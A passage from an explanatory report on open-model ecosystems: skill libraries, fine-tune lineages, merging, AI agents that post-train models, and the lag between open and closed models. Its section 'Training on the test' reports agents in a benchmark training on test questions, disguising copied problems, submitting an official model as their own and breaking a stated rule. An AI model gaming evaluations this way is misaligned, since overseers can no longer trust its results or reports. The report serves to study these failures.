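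With ordinary public skills, even this advantage disappears, and open models don't consistently gain more than Claude. On SkillsBench, Claude gained a little while Kimi and Qwen lost a little. Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger models are better at ignoring irrelevant instructions. On Terminal-Bench, the rewritten skills helped Kimi slightly more than they helped Claude, but helped Qwen less.

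Skills bring open models up to levels that closed models reach without them. GLM 5.1 with skills scored 58.4%, while GPT-5.5 without them scored 51.5%. This helps anyone who needs to run a model privately or cheaply, and it makes existing capabilities more widely available. It doesn't advance the frontier, because OpenAI's customers can download the same skills.

Closed companies also benefit from the community's work without paying for it. Zhang and colleagues found Claude mentioned in 25.4% of the skills they collected, and GPT-4 or OpenAI in 3.4%, so many volunteers are probably writing with a closed model in mind. Sernau saw Meta getting similar free labour from LLaMA, but closed companies can get it while keeping their weights private.

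## Do improvements carry over from one generation of models to the next?

Any model that can read a skill can use it, but fine-tunes, adapters and merges exist only as changes to particular weights. For such changes to add up over the years, people who build on each other's versions of a base model must keep most of what earlier contributors gained. They must also be able to move that work to a better base model when one comes out.

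### Family trees on Hugging Face

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on 1.86 million models and linked them into family trees using the parent models that uploaders had named. Most trees are wide and shallow. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants. Thirteen of its 18 children were compressed copies, and only two of the 18 had children of their own.

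Across the site, 191,072 fine-tuning links connect a parent model to a child. Only 40,922 models (equal to 21% of the number of links) have a recorded grandparent through such links, and 10,965 (6%) have a great-grandparent. A few lineages are nearly 40 generations deep, but those generations include merges, adapters and compressed copies.

The ten largest families grew slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, as one would expect if developers move to a newer base model after a while.

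The number of generations in a model's lineage doesn't measure its capability. A developer who uploads a model after each of 40 short training runs creates a 40-generation lineage, whether or not the last version is better than the first. Laufer and colleagues studied the models' tags and documentation but did not test their capabilities.

In their data, the licence differs in 15% of parent–child pairs, usually because the child has a more permissive one. Google's Gemma licence obliges people to pass its terms on, but some models under it have children under the MIT licence, which has no such condition. The makers of those children may be breaking the original terms. Children also list fewer languages than their parents, and the ones they keep tend to include English, though a model may still handle languages it no longer lists. On average, a child's documentation is about half as long as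 its parent's, and around 30% of derivatives have text that mentions automatic generation.

Two models fine-tuned from the same parent also resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. Random changes would produce the opposite pattern, so fine-tuners must be changing models in similar ways. Part of the resemblance may come from popular training programs that fill in the same tags and documentation.

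### How image understanding entered open model families

Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, used the same dataset to track one new ability, answering questions about images. Of 22,928 fine-tunes with a text-generating parent, only 50 (0.218%) had an image-and-text tag. The same change was even rarer in merges, at 12 of 11,594. If abilities spread easily through family trees, many more descendants of text models should have been able to read images.

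Once a model family could read images, it usually kept that ability. About two thirds of the fine-tunes of image-reading models could also read images, and 94.5% of all image-reading fine-tunes came from such models. But around 60% of image-reading models had no recorded parent. A major family's first image-reading model typically came out months after its first text model. The delay was about one month for Google's Gemma and 26 months for GLM.

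Cebrian compares this to founder effects in biology, where a few individuals start a new population and their traits dominate it. The reason is mostly technical. An ordinary fine-tune can't enable a text model to process images, because the model also needs a component that turns images into numbers it can use. Someone has to build that component and train it on many captioned pictures.

The 0.218% understates how much text models contribute. The name of one of the most reused image-reading models, LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, includes that of a text model, and Cebrian notes that many image-reading models contain an existing text model. Developers may upload these models without naming a parent, in which case the lineage data don't record the connection. Still, the community mostly got the ability to read images from a few larger projects and then adapted it, rather than developing it through a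 long series of small changes.

### How well do a model's relatives predict its scores?

Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, come closer to measuring inherited capability. Using 2,934 models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, they predicted a model's scores by averaging those of its parents and children. Across 200 test models of all kinds, these predictions had a correlation of 0.52 with the real scores, compared with 0.26 for predictions based on each model's size, architecture and type.

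They also conclude that specialised knowledge and hard reasoning stay close to the parent's level, while instruction following changes a lot. This conclusion rests mainly on a test within the Qwen2.5 7B family, where the correlation was 0.61 for multi-step reasoning, 0.43 for graduate science and 0.18 for instruction following. But that test had only 18 models, so even the 0.43 could be chance. In the larger test, the correlations for reasoning and instruction following were nearly the same, at 0.38 and 0.37, and science was a little higher, at 0.48.

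A high correlation also doesn't mean that children improve on their parents. If every child scored five points below its parent, the correlation would be perfect.

### Thirty rounds of training and averaging

To find out whether gains add up, researchers have to repeat the process deliberately and measure each round. Don-Yehiya, Venezian and colleagues (2022), in *ColD Fusion*, did this with RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. Colin Raffel was one of the team, and the method is close to what he had proposed in his essay:

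1. Each contributor downloads the current shared model and fine-tunes it on a private dataset.
2. The contributors upload their weights but not their data.
3. A central repository averages the weights, and the average becomes the shared model for the next round.

Every round here includes new training, so the weights can reach values that no earlier mixture could. Repeatedly merging the same fine-tunes, by contrast, can only approach their best mixture.

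The team ran 30 rounds with eight simulated contributors in each, drawn from 35 datasets. To test the shared model, they fine-tuned it separately on every dataset and compared the results with those from fine-tuning the original RoBERTa. After 30 rounds, the average gain was up to 2.33 points (2.19 in the conference version, *ColD Fusion*, 2023). Averaging once gained 0.92 points, and training one model on all the datasets together gained 1.62.

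Repetition helped, but the later rounds added little. If the first round added about as much as the single averaging, the other 29 rounds added roughly 0.05 points each.

In another experiment, Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept 12 datasets out of the rounds and used them only for testing. Performance on these rose until about the tenth round, levelled off and then dipped slightly. The team suspects the shared model had begun to overfit the limited set of datasets used in the rounds.

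In a simpler version with one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy kept rising as five contributors each added 5,000 new examples every round. When the team instead split a fixed 50,000 examples among different numbers of contributors, the final accuracy barely changed, though doubling the number of contributors delayed it by about two rounds. The total amount of data limited the accuracy, and the rounds let contributors approach that limit without sharing their data.

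One result does suggest that improvements could compound. When the team allowed only 100 training examples for each new task, the shared model scored 6.73 points higher than RoBERTa after 20 rounds. A newcomer with little data would therefore do much better by starting from the community's model, which could attract more contributors. But the experiment did not test whether it would, because the researchers had fixed the contributors in advance.

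### Sakana's evolving populations

In its first search for merging recipes, Sakana looked for one good combination of fixed parent models. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) describes the company's later method, M2N2, which keeps a population of models and lets merged models become parents. M2N2 picks two models and a random point in their list of weights, then mixes the weights before that point in one proportion and those after it in the opposite proportion. The merged model joins the population if it outperforms the worst member.

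In such a population, the best model's descendants can soon crowd out all the others, leaving nothing useful to combine. M2N2 counters this by splitting the credit for each test question among the models that answer it correctly. If ten models do, each gets a tenth of a point, but if only one does, it gets the full point. A mediocre model with one rare skill can therefore survive. M2N2 also pairs each parent with a partner that does well where the parent does badly.

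The main language-model test combined WizardMath with AgentEvol, a model for multi-step tasks such as shopping on a website. Both are derived from Llama 2 7B.

| Model | School maths (%) | Web shopping (score) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath (parent) | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| AgentEvol (parent) | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| One tuned mixing coefficient per layer | 47.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 |
| Ordinary genetic algorithm | 32.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |
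| M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |

M2N2 had the best average, but its model lost almost half of WizardMath's mathematical ability and did worse than each parent at that parent's own task. M2N2 did better with image generators. A merge of four of them matched Japanese captions slightly better than its best parent did (84.9% against 84.0%), and it still worked in English even though the search had used only Japanese.

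Without the protection for diversity, progress stopped early. In a small experiment on recognising handwritten digits, merging models made the ordinary genetic algorithm improve faster at first but settle on a worse solution. Smaller M2N2 populations had the same problem. In the language-model test, the ordinary algorithm's whole population became near copies of one model.

M2N2 could evolve digit classifiers from random weights because it made small random changes as well as merging models. Abrantes and colleagues left these changes out for the large models, where they don't work well, so those populations could only recombine what the parents already had. More diversity makes such a search last longer, but only up to a point, since models that have drifted too far apart can't merge.

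### Moving a fine-tune to a new base model

All of this work depends on one set of starting weights. When developers switch to a separately trained base model, the old merges and adapters no longer fit its internal units.

A new release sometimes descends from the old one, though, and then there is a simple way to carry a fine-tune over. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, subtract the old base model from its fine-tune and add the difference to the new base model:

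new fine-tune ≈ new base + (old fine-tune − old base)

The difference is a task vector, which is then applied to another version of the model. One experiment took the task vector from Meta's own instruction training of Llama 3.0 and applied it to Llama 3.1, using the 8-billion-weight version of each.

| Model | School maths (%) | Competition maths (%) | Graduate science (%) | General knowledge (%) | Following instructions (%) |
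|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0, Meta's post-training | 81.1 | 28.8 | 31.5 | 64.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1, pretrained only | 56.6 | 19.3 | 21.9 | 66.8 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 plus the 3.0 update | 79.8 | 29.9 | 32.6 | 65.1 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1, Meta's post-training | 86.5 | 50.3 | 31.3 | 72.9 | 80.5 |

The transfer works remarkably well for a method that requires no training. It preserves the old gains but, except in following instructions, adds little from the new version. The first and third rows differ by less than two points on the other four tests, and Meta's newer post-training is far ahead in competition maths.

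The same happened with fine-tunes for particular languages. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the post-trained Llama 3.0 on Turkish, which raised its score on a Turkish knowledge test from 30.8% to 43.2%. Adding the same weight update to Llama 3.1 raised its score from 27.7% to 43.2%. For Malagasy, Llama 3.1 with the update scored 1.5 points higher than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0. For Sinhala, the official Llama 3.1 (33.0%) already scored higher than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0 (29.0%), and adding the update lowered its score slightly, to 32.3%.

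To see when transfer fails, the team took five checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo 2, an open 7-billion-weight model. They fine-tuned each one on the same 220,000 maths examples, then moved the updates between checkpoints. The table gives scores on school maths problems.

| | Checkpoint 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning (%) | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| With the previous checkpoint's update (%) | – | 26.6 | 39.8 | 68.6 | 77.1 |
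| With checkpoint 1's update (%) | – | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| Fine-tuned directly (%) | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

Transferring the update between the last two checkpoints did slightly better than new training. But applying the update from checkpoint 1 to checkpoint 5 cut checkpoint 5's score from 65.5% to 19.6%. Lin and colleagues use the basins described earlier to explain that transfer works when the two base models are close enough for the loss to stay low between them.

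They also conclude that stronger models make better use of a transferred update. That is harder to tell from this experiment, because the two strongest checkpoints are also the closest together, with only 6,000 training steps between them, compared with about 300,000 between the first and second.

All five checkpoints come from one model's development, so moving from Llama to Qwen would be much harder. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) applies the re-basin idea to task vectors to move fine-tuning to a new release without retraining or extra data. For models with different numbers of layers, it only suggests workarounds, such as removing layers from the deeper model or repeating the last block of the shallower one.

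### What survives a change of base model

The last row of the table shows a more dependable way to carry work over. The maths examples, from the open post-training project Tülu 3, improved every checkpoint, including the ones that old weight updates ruined. Lin and colleagues also trained the models with Tülu's published program, open-instruct, and scored them with a shared testing program, lm-evaluation-harness. The test, a set of school maths problems, dates from 2021. So one experiment reused a dataset, training code, testing code and a test that other people had made, and none of these depended on a particular set of weights.

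DeepSeek's reasoning data improved both Qwen and Llama models. So people who can't move their weights to a new base model can still rebuild the fine-tune from its data. They have to pay for the training again each time, which matters more for a large reinforcement-learning run than for a $100 adapter.

Even data lose some of their value as base models improve. Tülu's examples added 36 points at checkpoint 3 but only 10 at checkpoint 5. This is partly because the model already scored 65.5% at checkpoint 5 and had less room to gain, but direct fine-tuning also removed a smaller share of its mistakes, 29% compared with 48% at checkpoint 3. Between the two checkpoints, OLMo's developers had added a stage of pre-training on high-quality and specialised text, including material for science and maths, which taught the model part of what the fine-tuning data would have taught it.

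Tests also survive a change of base model, but only until models come close to full marks on them.

### What repeated rounds can lose

Each round of fine-tuning can damage abilities that it doesn't train. Losses too small to notice in one round can still add up. If every round keeps 98% of some unrelated skill, 82% is left after ten rounds and 45% after 40. The usual protection is to keep training on the old tasks. ColD Fusion does this by returning to the same datasets in later rounds, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues think that later rounds can also correct overfitting by earlier contributors. Averaging several contributions at a time made the process more stable.

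Training on text from other models carries a different risk, which researchers call model collapse. Suppose a teacher model solves a problem by an unusual but correct method 1% of the time, and someone collects 100 of its solutions. The chance that none of them uses the method is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. A student model trained only on those solutions may never use the method, and then it won't appear in the solutions used to train the next model either. Over many generations, rare methods, facts and phrasings disappear this way, while common mistakes can spread.

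Larger samples make the loss much less likely. With 1,000 solutions, the chance of missing the method falls to about 0.004%. Keeping the original data in every round also helps, because a later student can learn what an earlier one missed. Filtering out wrong answers keeps many errors from spreading, but it can't bring back a correct method that is no longer in the data.

### How much of its lead does the community keep?

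Suppose that with each new base model, the community's work adds 10 points to what the official version can do, and that a share r of its earlier lead survives the change. The lead then follows

next lead = r × old lead + 10

If nothing carries over, the lead is 10 points in every generation. If half carries over, the lead rises to 15, then 17.5, and never passes 20. It keeps growing for long only if nearly everything carries over, and if everything does (r = 1), it grows by 10 points each generation without limit.

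Improvements stored in a model's weights carry over well between close versions of that model, but hardly at all between unrelated models. Data and code carry over better, but official developers can use them too. When they do, the community's work still makes models better but no longer gives the community a lead over those developers. This probably happens often with good open datasets.

In experiments within a single base model, most of the gain comes in the early rounds when the data or the parent models stay fixed, which best fits saturation. Gains accumulate for longer when every round uses new data. Neither ColD Fusion nor M2N2 has shown compounding.

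## What changes when AI agents do the fine-tuning?

Gains last longer when every round brings new training, and so far that training has needed people to find suitable data, choose the settings, work out why a run failed and test the result. If this work takes a competent engineer two days at $80 an hour, plus $30 of processor time, a fine-tune costs about $1,300, nearly all of it for labour. That cost limits how many variants a community can make and test.

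An AI agent could remove most of that cost. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) describe a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 spent nine hours and twenty minutes training a small model to write Python functions. Using Claude cost $4.62, and the processor cost at most about $30. At $35 each, a thousand fine-tunes by agents would cost as much as 27 by the engineer.

### Ten hours on one processor

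PostTrainBench measures how good such fine-tunes are. It gives an agent a pretrained base model, a test to improve on, one Nvidia H100 processor and ten hours. It uses four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, and seven tests, which makes 28 pairings. The agent can search the internet and run the test any number of times, but it gets no training data or starter code. It may not train on the test questions, alter the testing program or start from any other model.

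The Python run started with Google's Gemma 3 4B, which at first solved none of the problems it tried. Claude found a public dataset, wrote a filter to keep out test questions, and began training on 203,178 examples. That attempt timed out after nearly six hours. Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing file, and used the remaining time for a slightly larger run. The final model solved 37.3% of the problems, compared with 69.5% for Google's post-trained version.

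The overall score averages the four base models and gives each test a weight proportional to

1 / (official score − base score)

where the official score is that of the version post-trained by the base model's own developer. As a result, closing the whole gap on any one test adds the same amount to the overall score, about 6.2 points.

The next table shows how much agents have improved. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best agent in March 2026. The two newer results come from *TrainExplorer* (2026), a November paper from Alibaba and several Chinese universities. They are for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the paper's own system, which runs on the open-weight model GLM-5.2.

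| Test | Base model, examples in prompt (%) | Opus 4.6 (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | TrainExplorer (%) | Official versions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 5.1 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 22.6 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 19.1 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 31.5 | 24.7 | 64.0 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
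| GSM8K (school maths) | 45.0 | 41.0 | 69.5 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 7.2 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 1.7 | 75.9 | 94.4 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| Weighted average | 18.1 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

Without training or examples in the prompt, the base models score 7.5%, about a third of the March result. They often fail because they answer in the wrong format, and putting a few worked examples in the prompt raises their score to 18.1%. Opus 4.6's lead over that figure comes entirely from BFCL, which contributes 5.5 points. On the other six tests combined, ten hours of training produced slightly lower scores than adding the examples to the prompt.

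In March, the best system had closed 15% of the gap between 18.1% and the official versions' score. In November, the best system had closed 63%. The organisers tightened the rules against cheating between the two dates, but this hardly affected the scores of older models.

Agents have since come even closer to matching Alibaba's own version of Qwen3 4B, one of the four base models. *RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists results on a newer version of the benchmark, which drops BFCL. The version fine-tuned by Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scores 53.7% and the one by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50.8%, compared with 61.2% for Alibaba's. Fable 5.1's version beats Alibaba's in writing, health advice and programming, but scores only 25.3% in competition maths, where Alibaba's scores 53.3%.

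### One model for each test

These comparisons favor the agents, because an agent trains a separate model for each test. Alibaba's scores all come from one model, which also has to hold conversations and do much else that the benchmark doesn't measure. In one of the March runs, GPT-5.1 Codex Max only had to train Gemma to call functions correctly, and it raised the model's score on BFCL to 89%. Google's official version, which was built as a general assistant, scores 67%.

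Merging might combine several of these specialists into one model, since they all start from the same base. In MergeBench, the best merges of specialists made from pretrained base models kept 77% to 93% of the specialists' scores. Neither Rank and colleagues nor the TrainExplorer team reports trying this.

The agents also use the test itself to choose their final model. TrainExplorer submits whichever model scored highest during its search, and AIME has only 30 questions. Its best AIME score during the search was 33.3%, but when the team retested the final models three times each, they averaged at most 26.7% for each of the four base models. Retesting removes only some of the luck, because the system picked the winner using the same questions.

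Finally, all the base models are small. *TrainExplorer* reports that nobody has yet tested its method on larger models, in training across many processors or in general-purpose post-training.

### A library of published training methods

GLM-5.2 scores 31.7% in Claude Code and 39.0% in TrainExplorer. The difference comes from how TrainExplorer organises the work:

1. Before any training, a planning agent searches a library of more than 300 research papers, reads summaries first and details when needed, and picks data sources and training methods that might suit the task.
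2. A second agent chooses an earlier attempt and proposes one change to it.
3. A third writes the code for that change, leaves everything else as it was, and runs the training.
4. A fourth compares the new model's score and answers with those of the earlier attempt, then records what the change did.

The team tested TrainExplorer's two main ideas separately on the smallest base model. The full system scored 37.8%. The score fell to 34.2% when the agent could change several things at once, and to 32.5% without the library of published methods. Claude Code with GLM-5.2 scored 33.0% on the same base model, so without the library, changing one thing at a time gave TrainExplorer no advantage.

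TrainExplorer's 2.8-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is less informative. GPT-5.6 Sol ran in OpenAI's ordinary Codex program without the library, but OpenAI's customers could give it one. The lead is also within the ordinary variation between runs. When Rank and colleagues repeated whole runs, the overall scores of leading agents had standard deviations of 1.1 to 4.5 points.

Simpler written advice helps as well. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) packages the habits of experienced engineers as instructions and scripts for preparing data, training, testing and keeping a log. For example, the agent must try a small run before a large one and look at individual wrong answers before planning the next attempt. This raised GPT-5.4's score from 23.2% to 26.9% and an open-weight DeepSeek model's from 12.1% to 19.6%. Some of the parts depend on each other, though. On the 4-billion-weight Qwen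 model, the agent scored 32.6% with AutoTrainess and 26.7% without it, but only 20.2% when just the training instructions were removed.

*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) reports a similar effect on three tests. An agent working alone closed 48.6% of the gap to the official model. With a journal of its experiments, a library of training advice and a second agent to diagnose failures, it closed 75.1%.

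This kind of know-how is a shared part, like the skill libraries discussed earlier. It also addresses agents' tendency to do the same thing, a weakness that matters for a community of them. In the March study, every agent relied mainly on training with example answers, and only Claude models tried reinforcement learning. In Claude Code, GLM-5.2 changed its training objective or data source from one run to the next only 9.5% of the time, compared with 37.5% in TrainExplorer. *Athanor* (2026) describes a team of agents that all settled on a single collection of training data.

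If most AI agents start from the same popular dataset and method, a thousand fine-tunes may include far fewer distinct models. Merging them will then add little, and further fine-tunes will mostly repeat old experiments.

### Training on the test

Rank and colleagues had an AI model inspect the code and data from each run for cheating. It flagged 23 cases of training on test material across five agents. Opus 4.6, the highest-scoring agent, accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came second, had none, so cheating wasn't necessary for a high score.

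Some of the methods were crude. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions from the science test, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that this was meant to overfit the model to the test. Opus 4.6 used methods that were harder to spot. It once copied programming problems into its training data and changed the function names but kept the instructions and solutions. It also studied which BFCL questions, by number, its model had failed and generated training examples to match.

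Kimi K2.5 broke the rules by submitting Alibaba's finished, official version of Qwen3 1.7B after its own attempts to train the model had produced only garbage. It disclosed this in a note in the code. Early in another run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service, but it did so four and a half hours later. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text available to the model.

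Some violations may have been accidental. The public files for BFCL label the test questions "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly used them as training data. The AI inspector can also miss violations or report ones that didn't happen.

PostTrainBench could catch these cases because it kept the agents' code and data, and it gave those runs the base model's score. Nobody does this for ordinary uploads to Hugging Face, so a contaminated model would keep its high score there and could pass the test answers on through merges, as described earlier. If one fine-tune in seven were contaminated, a merge of ten chosen at random would have a 79% chance of including at least one contaminated model. A substituted model would also list the wrong parent, making the family tree inaccurate.

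Cheating could also spread from one generation of agents to the next. Developers have started to train agents on records of earlier training runs, and if they choose records by final score alone, the new agent will learn from the successful cheats. Both teams described below removed runs that involved cheating, but this requires a reliable way to detect it.

### What can an agent change about itself?

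Researchers often describe this field as work towards "recursive self-improvement". The term covers three different abilities, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

In TrainExplorer, GLM-5.2 improves a much smaller model, but its own weights don't change. However good the small model becomes, it doesn't help GLM-5.2 do the next job better.

An agent can also rewrite its own program, the code around the language model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that does this. Its name refers to a theoretical design that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003. As *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains, Schmidhuber's machine would change its code only after proving that the change was an improvement. The Darwin version uses tests instead of proofs:

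1. Choose one agent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. Have it modify its own code to produce a new version.
3. Test the new version on programming tasks.
4. Add it to the archive if it works, and otherwise discard it.

The archive keeps mediocre versions as well as the current best one, because a mediocre version may lead to a better one later. Scores rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

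This is real self-modification, and its gains could plausibly compound. Editing the program is a programming task, so an agent that programs better should also make better edits. But the language model's weights stayed fixed, and they limit what any surrounding program can achieve. The rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive were fixed too. A later system, Hyperagents, also lets the agent edit the procedure that produces its modifications.

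The third possibility, that an agent improves its own weights, exists in limited forms. Zheng and colleagues cite SEAL, a system in which a model learns to generate its own fine-tuning data and instructions for the update. In their own experiment, another partial case, they collected 350 complete records of agents training other models and used them to fine-tune GLM-5.3, an open model. GLM-5.3 itself judged the decisions in those records, and the team trained it only on messages whose decisions it had judged sound.

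This raised GLM-5.3's score as a trainer of Qwen3 4B from 36.6% to 48.2%. Training on the full records, including the bad decisions, gave 45.6%. The records contained material related to HumanEval, but that test accounts for only about half a point of the gain. The team tried only one target model, which is a larger limitation. Although GLM-5.3 helped select its own training data, people designed the method and ran the training.

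### The missing step

Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) came close to building a loop from open parts in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*. They turned published research into 281 training tasks, each with data and a working test, and had frontier models attempt them. They kept 324 sessions that improved the target model without obvious mistakes, then fine-tuned an open Qwen model with 35 billion weights on the records of those sessions.

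Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1% to 29.9%, slightly above the 27.8% that GPT-5.5 scored in the same set-up. Before the fine-tuning, it completed at least one training run in only 15 of the 28 pairings. Afterwards, it did so in all 28 and improved the target model in 26. The project also reused a lot of other people's work, including Alibaba's weights, the AutoTrainess instructions and datasets from Hugging Face, and it published its own data for others to use.

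But Gao and colleagues say that they "do not close the loop". Their agent learned from stronger models and then trained smaller ones. Closing the loop would mean having the agent train an improved version of itself and checking that the new version was also a better trainer.

One generation of fine-tuning might cost around $10,000 in processor time, which a university group could afford, so cost isn't the main obstacle. At the 12 bytes per weight estimated earlier, full fine-tuning of a 35-billion-weight model needs about 420 gigabytes of memory, or six large processors, while an adapter on a compressed copy would fit on one. Collecting the session records costs more. If 56% of sessions are good enough to keep, as in one of Gao and colleagues' samples, 324 usable sessions require about 580 attempts of up to five hours each, or up to roughly $8,700 at $3 an hour. A full PostTrainBench run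 adds $840.

One successful generation wouldn't show compounding, just as a few weeks of results in 2023 couldn't. The gains would have to continue for several rounds without shrinking, and there is already a sign that they might shrink. Many of the 281 tasks involved difficult maths, but the frontier models' attempts at them rarely improved the target model, so the filter removed nearly all of those records. The resulting agent then made no progress in competition maths on a shorter version of PostTrainBench. An agent that learns only from its own successes would face this problem in every round, because it would get no examples of the tasks it most needs to learn.

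It would also still need someone else's pretrained model to start from, since none of these experiments produced a new one.

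## Is the open ecosystem improving faster than the leading developers?

Most of the evidence so far compares a modified model with the one it came from. Sernau forecast that open models would overtake the leading closed models. Testing that forecast requires comparing the best open model with the best closed one over several years, regardless of how they gained their abilities.

The usual measure is the lag, or how many months open models trail the leading developers' models. A constant lag means both are improving at the same speed, so open models can overtake only if the lag shrinks to zero. To close a four-month lag in two years, for example, they would have to make in 24 months the progress that took the leaders 28, which is about 17% faster.

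The lag can shorten without the gap in capability shrinking, because the gap is roughly the lag multiplied by the speed of the frontier. Epoch AI tracks that speed with its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a score with no fixed maximum. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A lag of three and a half months at 14 points a year is a gap of about 4 points, the same as a lag of eight months at 6 points a year.

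### Three months, four months or seven?

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by three months on average, or about 7 ECI points. That figure covered the period since January 2023. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points. The method works like this:

1. For each day, take the open-weight model with the highest ECI score released by then.
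2. Find the latest date on which the frontier model was not significantly better than it.
3. Count the days since that date, then average over the whole period.

The measured lag depends heavily on how "significantly" is defined. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. This test is generous because an open model can count as level when it is probably worse. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. At the frontier's current speed, a gap of 8 points also equals nearly seven months of progress.

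Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6. Five months earlier, Google had released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. By the stricter rule, Kimi was at least five months behind. But Epoch AI's error range for Kimi is 148.4 to 159.3, so the two could well count as equal under the generous rule.

The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind. The older figure is an average over almost three years and the newer one over five months, and the choice of rule changes the estimate by more than this one-month rise. Neither estimate suggests that the lag is shrinking.

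Later estimates mostly cover narrower skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings with their dates, includes one on cybersecurity and one on working out furniture assembly from photographs. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also tested cybersecurity. The newest general figure is in Lambert's *Podcast #21* (2026), recorded at the start of December.

| Published | Comparison | Lag (months) | Source |
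|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability, 2023–2025 | 3 | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General capability, January–May 2026 | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Cybersecurity (GLM-5.2) | 4–7 | AISI |
| September 2026 | Furniture assembly | 7 | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity (GLM-5.3) | 6–7 | Epoch AI |
| December 2026 | General capability, Chinese open models | 4–6 | Lambert |

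AISI's result is the most encouraging for open models, because its earlier tests had found a longer lag, of 6 to 10 months. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On longer exercises in simulated networks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, agrees that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but finds it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's figure for the newer GLM-5.3 is at the upper end of AISI's range, so it gives no sign that the gap kept narrowing. It doesn't prove that the narrowing stopped, because the two teams used different tests.

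### Why public tests may flatter open models

Epoch AI warns that its estimates probably understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise their scores on public ones. They can do this without training on the actual questions. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, many companies buy training data that targets the benchmarks where they trail. American companies do it too, but Interconnects thinks Z.ai probably cares slightly more about public scores because those scores directly affect its share price.

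Changing a test can greatly change a model's rank, as happened in October 2026. Moonshot's newly released Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked about fourth on the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Days later, Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of the index, which had more private questions and gave science a quarter of the weight. Eight closed models then ranked above Kimi, which scored about 20 points below Astra on one of the science tests.

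Lambert thinks the old index made open models look better than they were, but he also doubts private tests. Outsiders can't find the mistakes in hidden questions, so they have to trust the company that wrote them. Open models could also do worse in science simply because their developers have concentrated on coding, where there is more demand.

Benchmark scores also miss some of what users care about. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 may outscore Anthropic's Fable 5 on their own set of tests, but that they still prefer Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to the limits of benchmarks.

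Outsiders also can't test the models that developers have finished but not released. OpenAI and Anthropic often spend months testing a model before release, while Z.ai probably takes days. Interconnects considers this difference the most likely main reason that Chinese developers stay so close, because they can use those months to keep improving their scores. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic took about 114 days to get from a trained Mythos model to the release of Fable. If an open developer released its model immediately, a six-month lag between releases would mean a lag of nearly ten months between finished models. But OpenAI took even longer to release GPT-4, 218 days, so longer testing can't explain why open models look closer now than they did in 2023.

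### The case that open models are catching up

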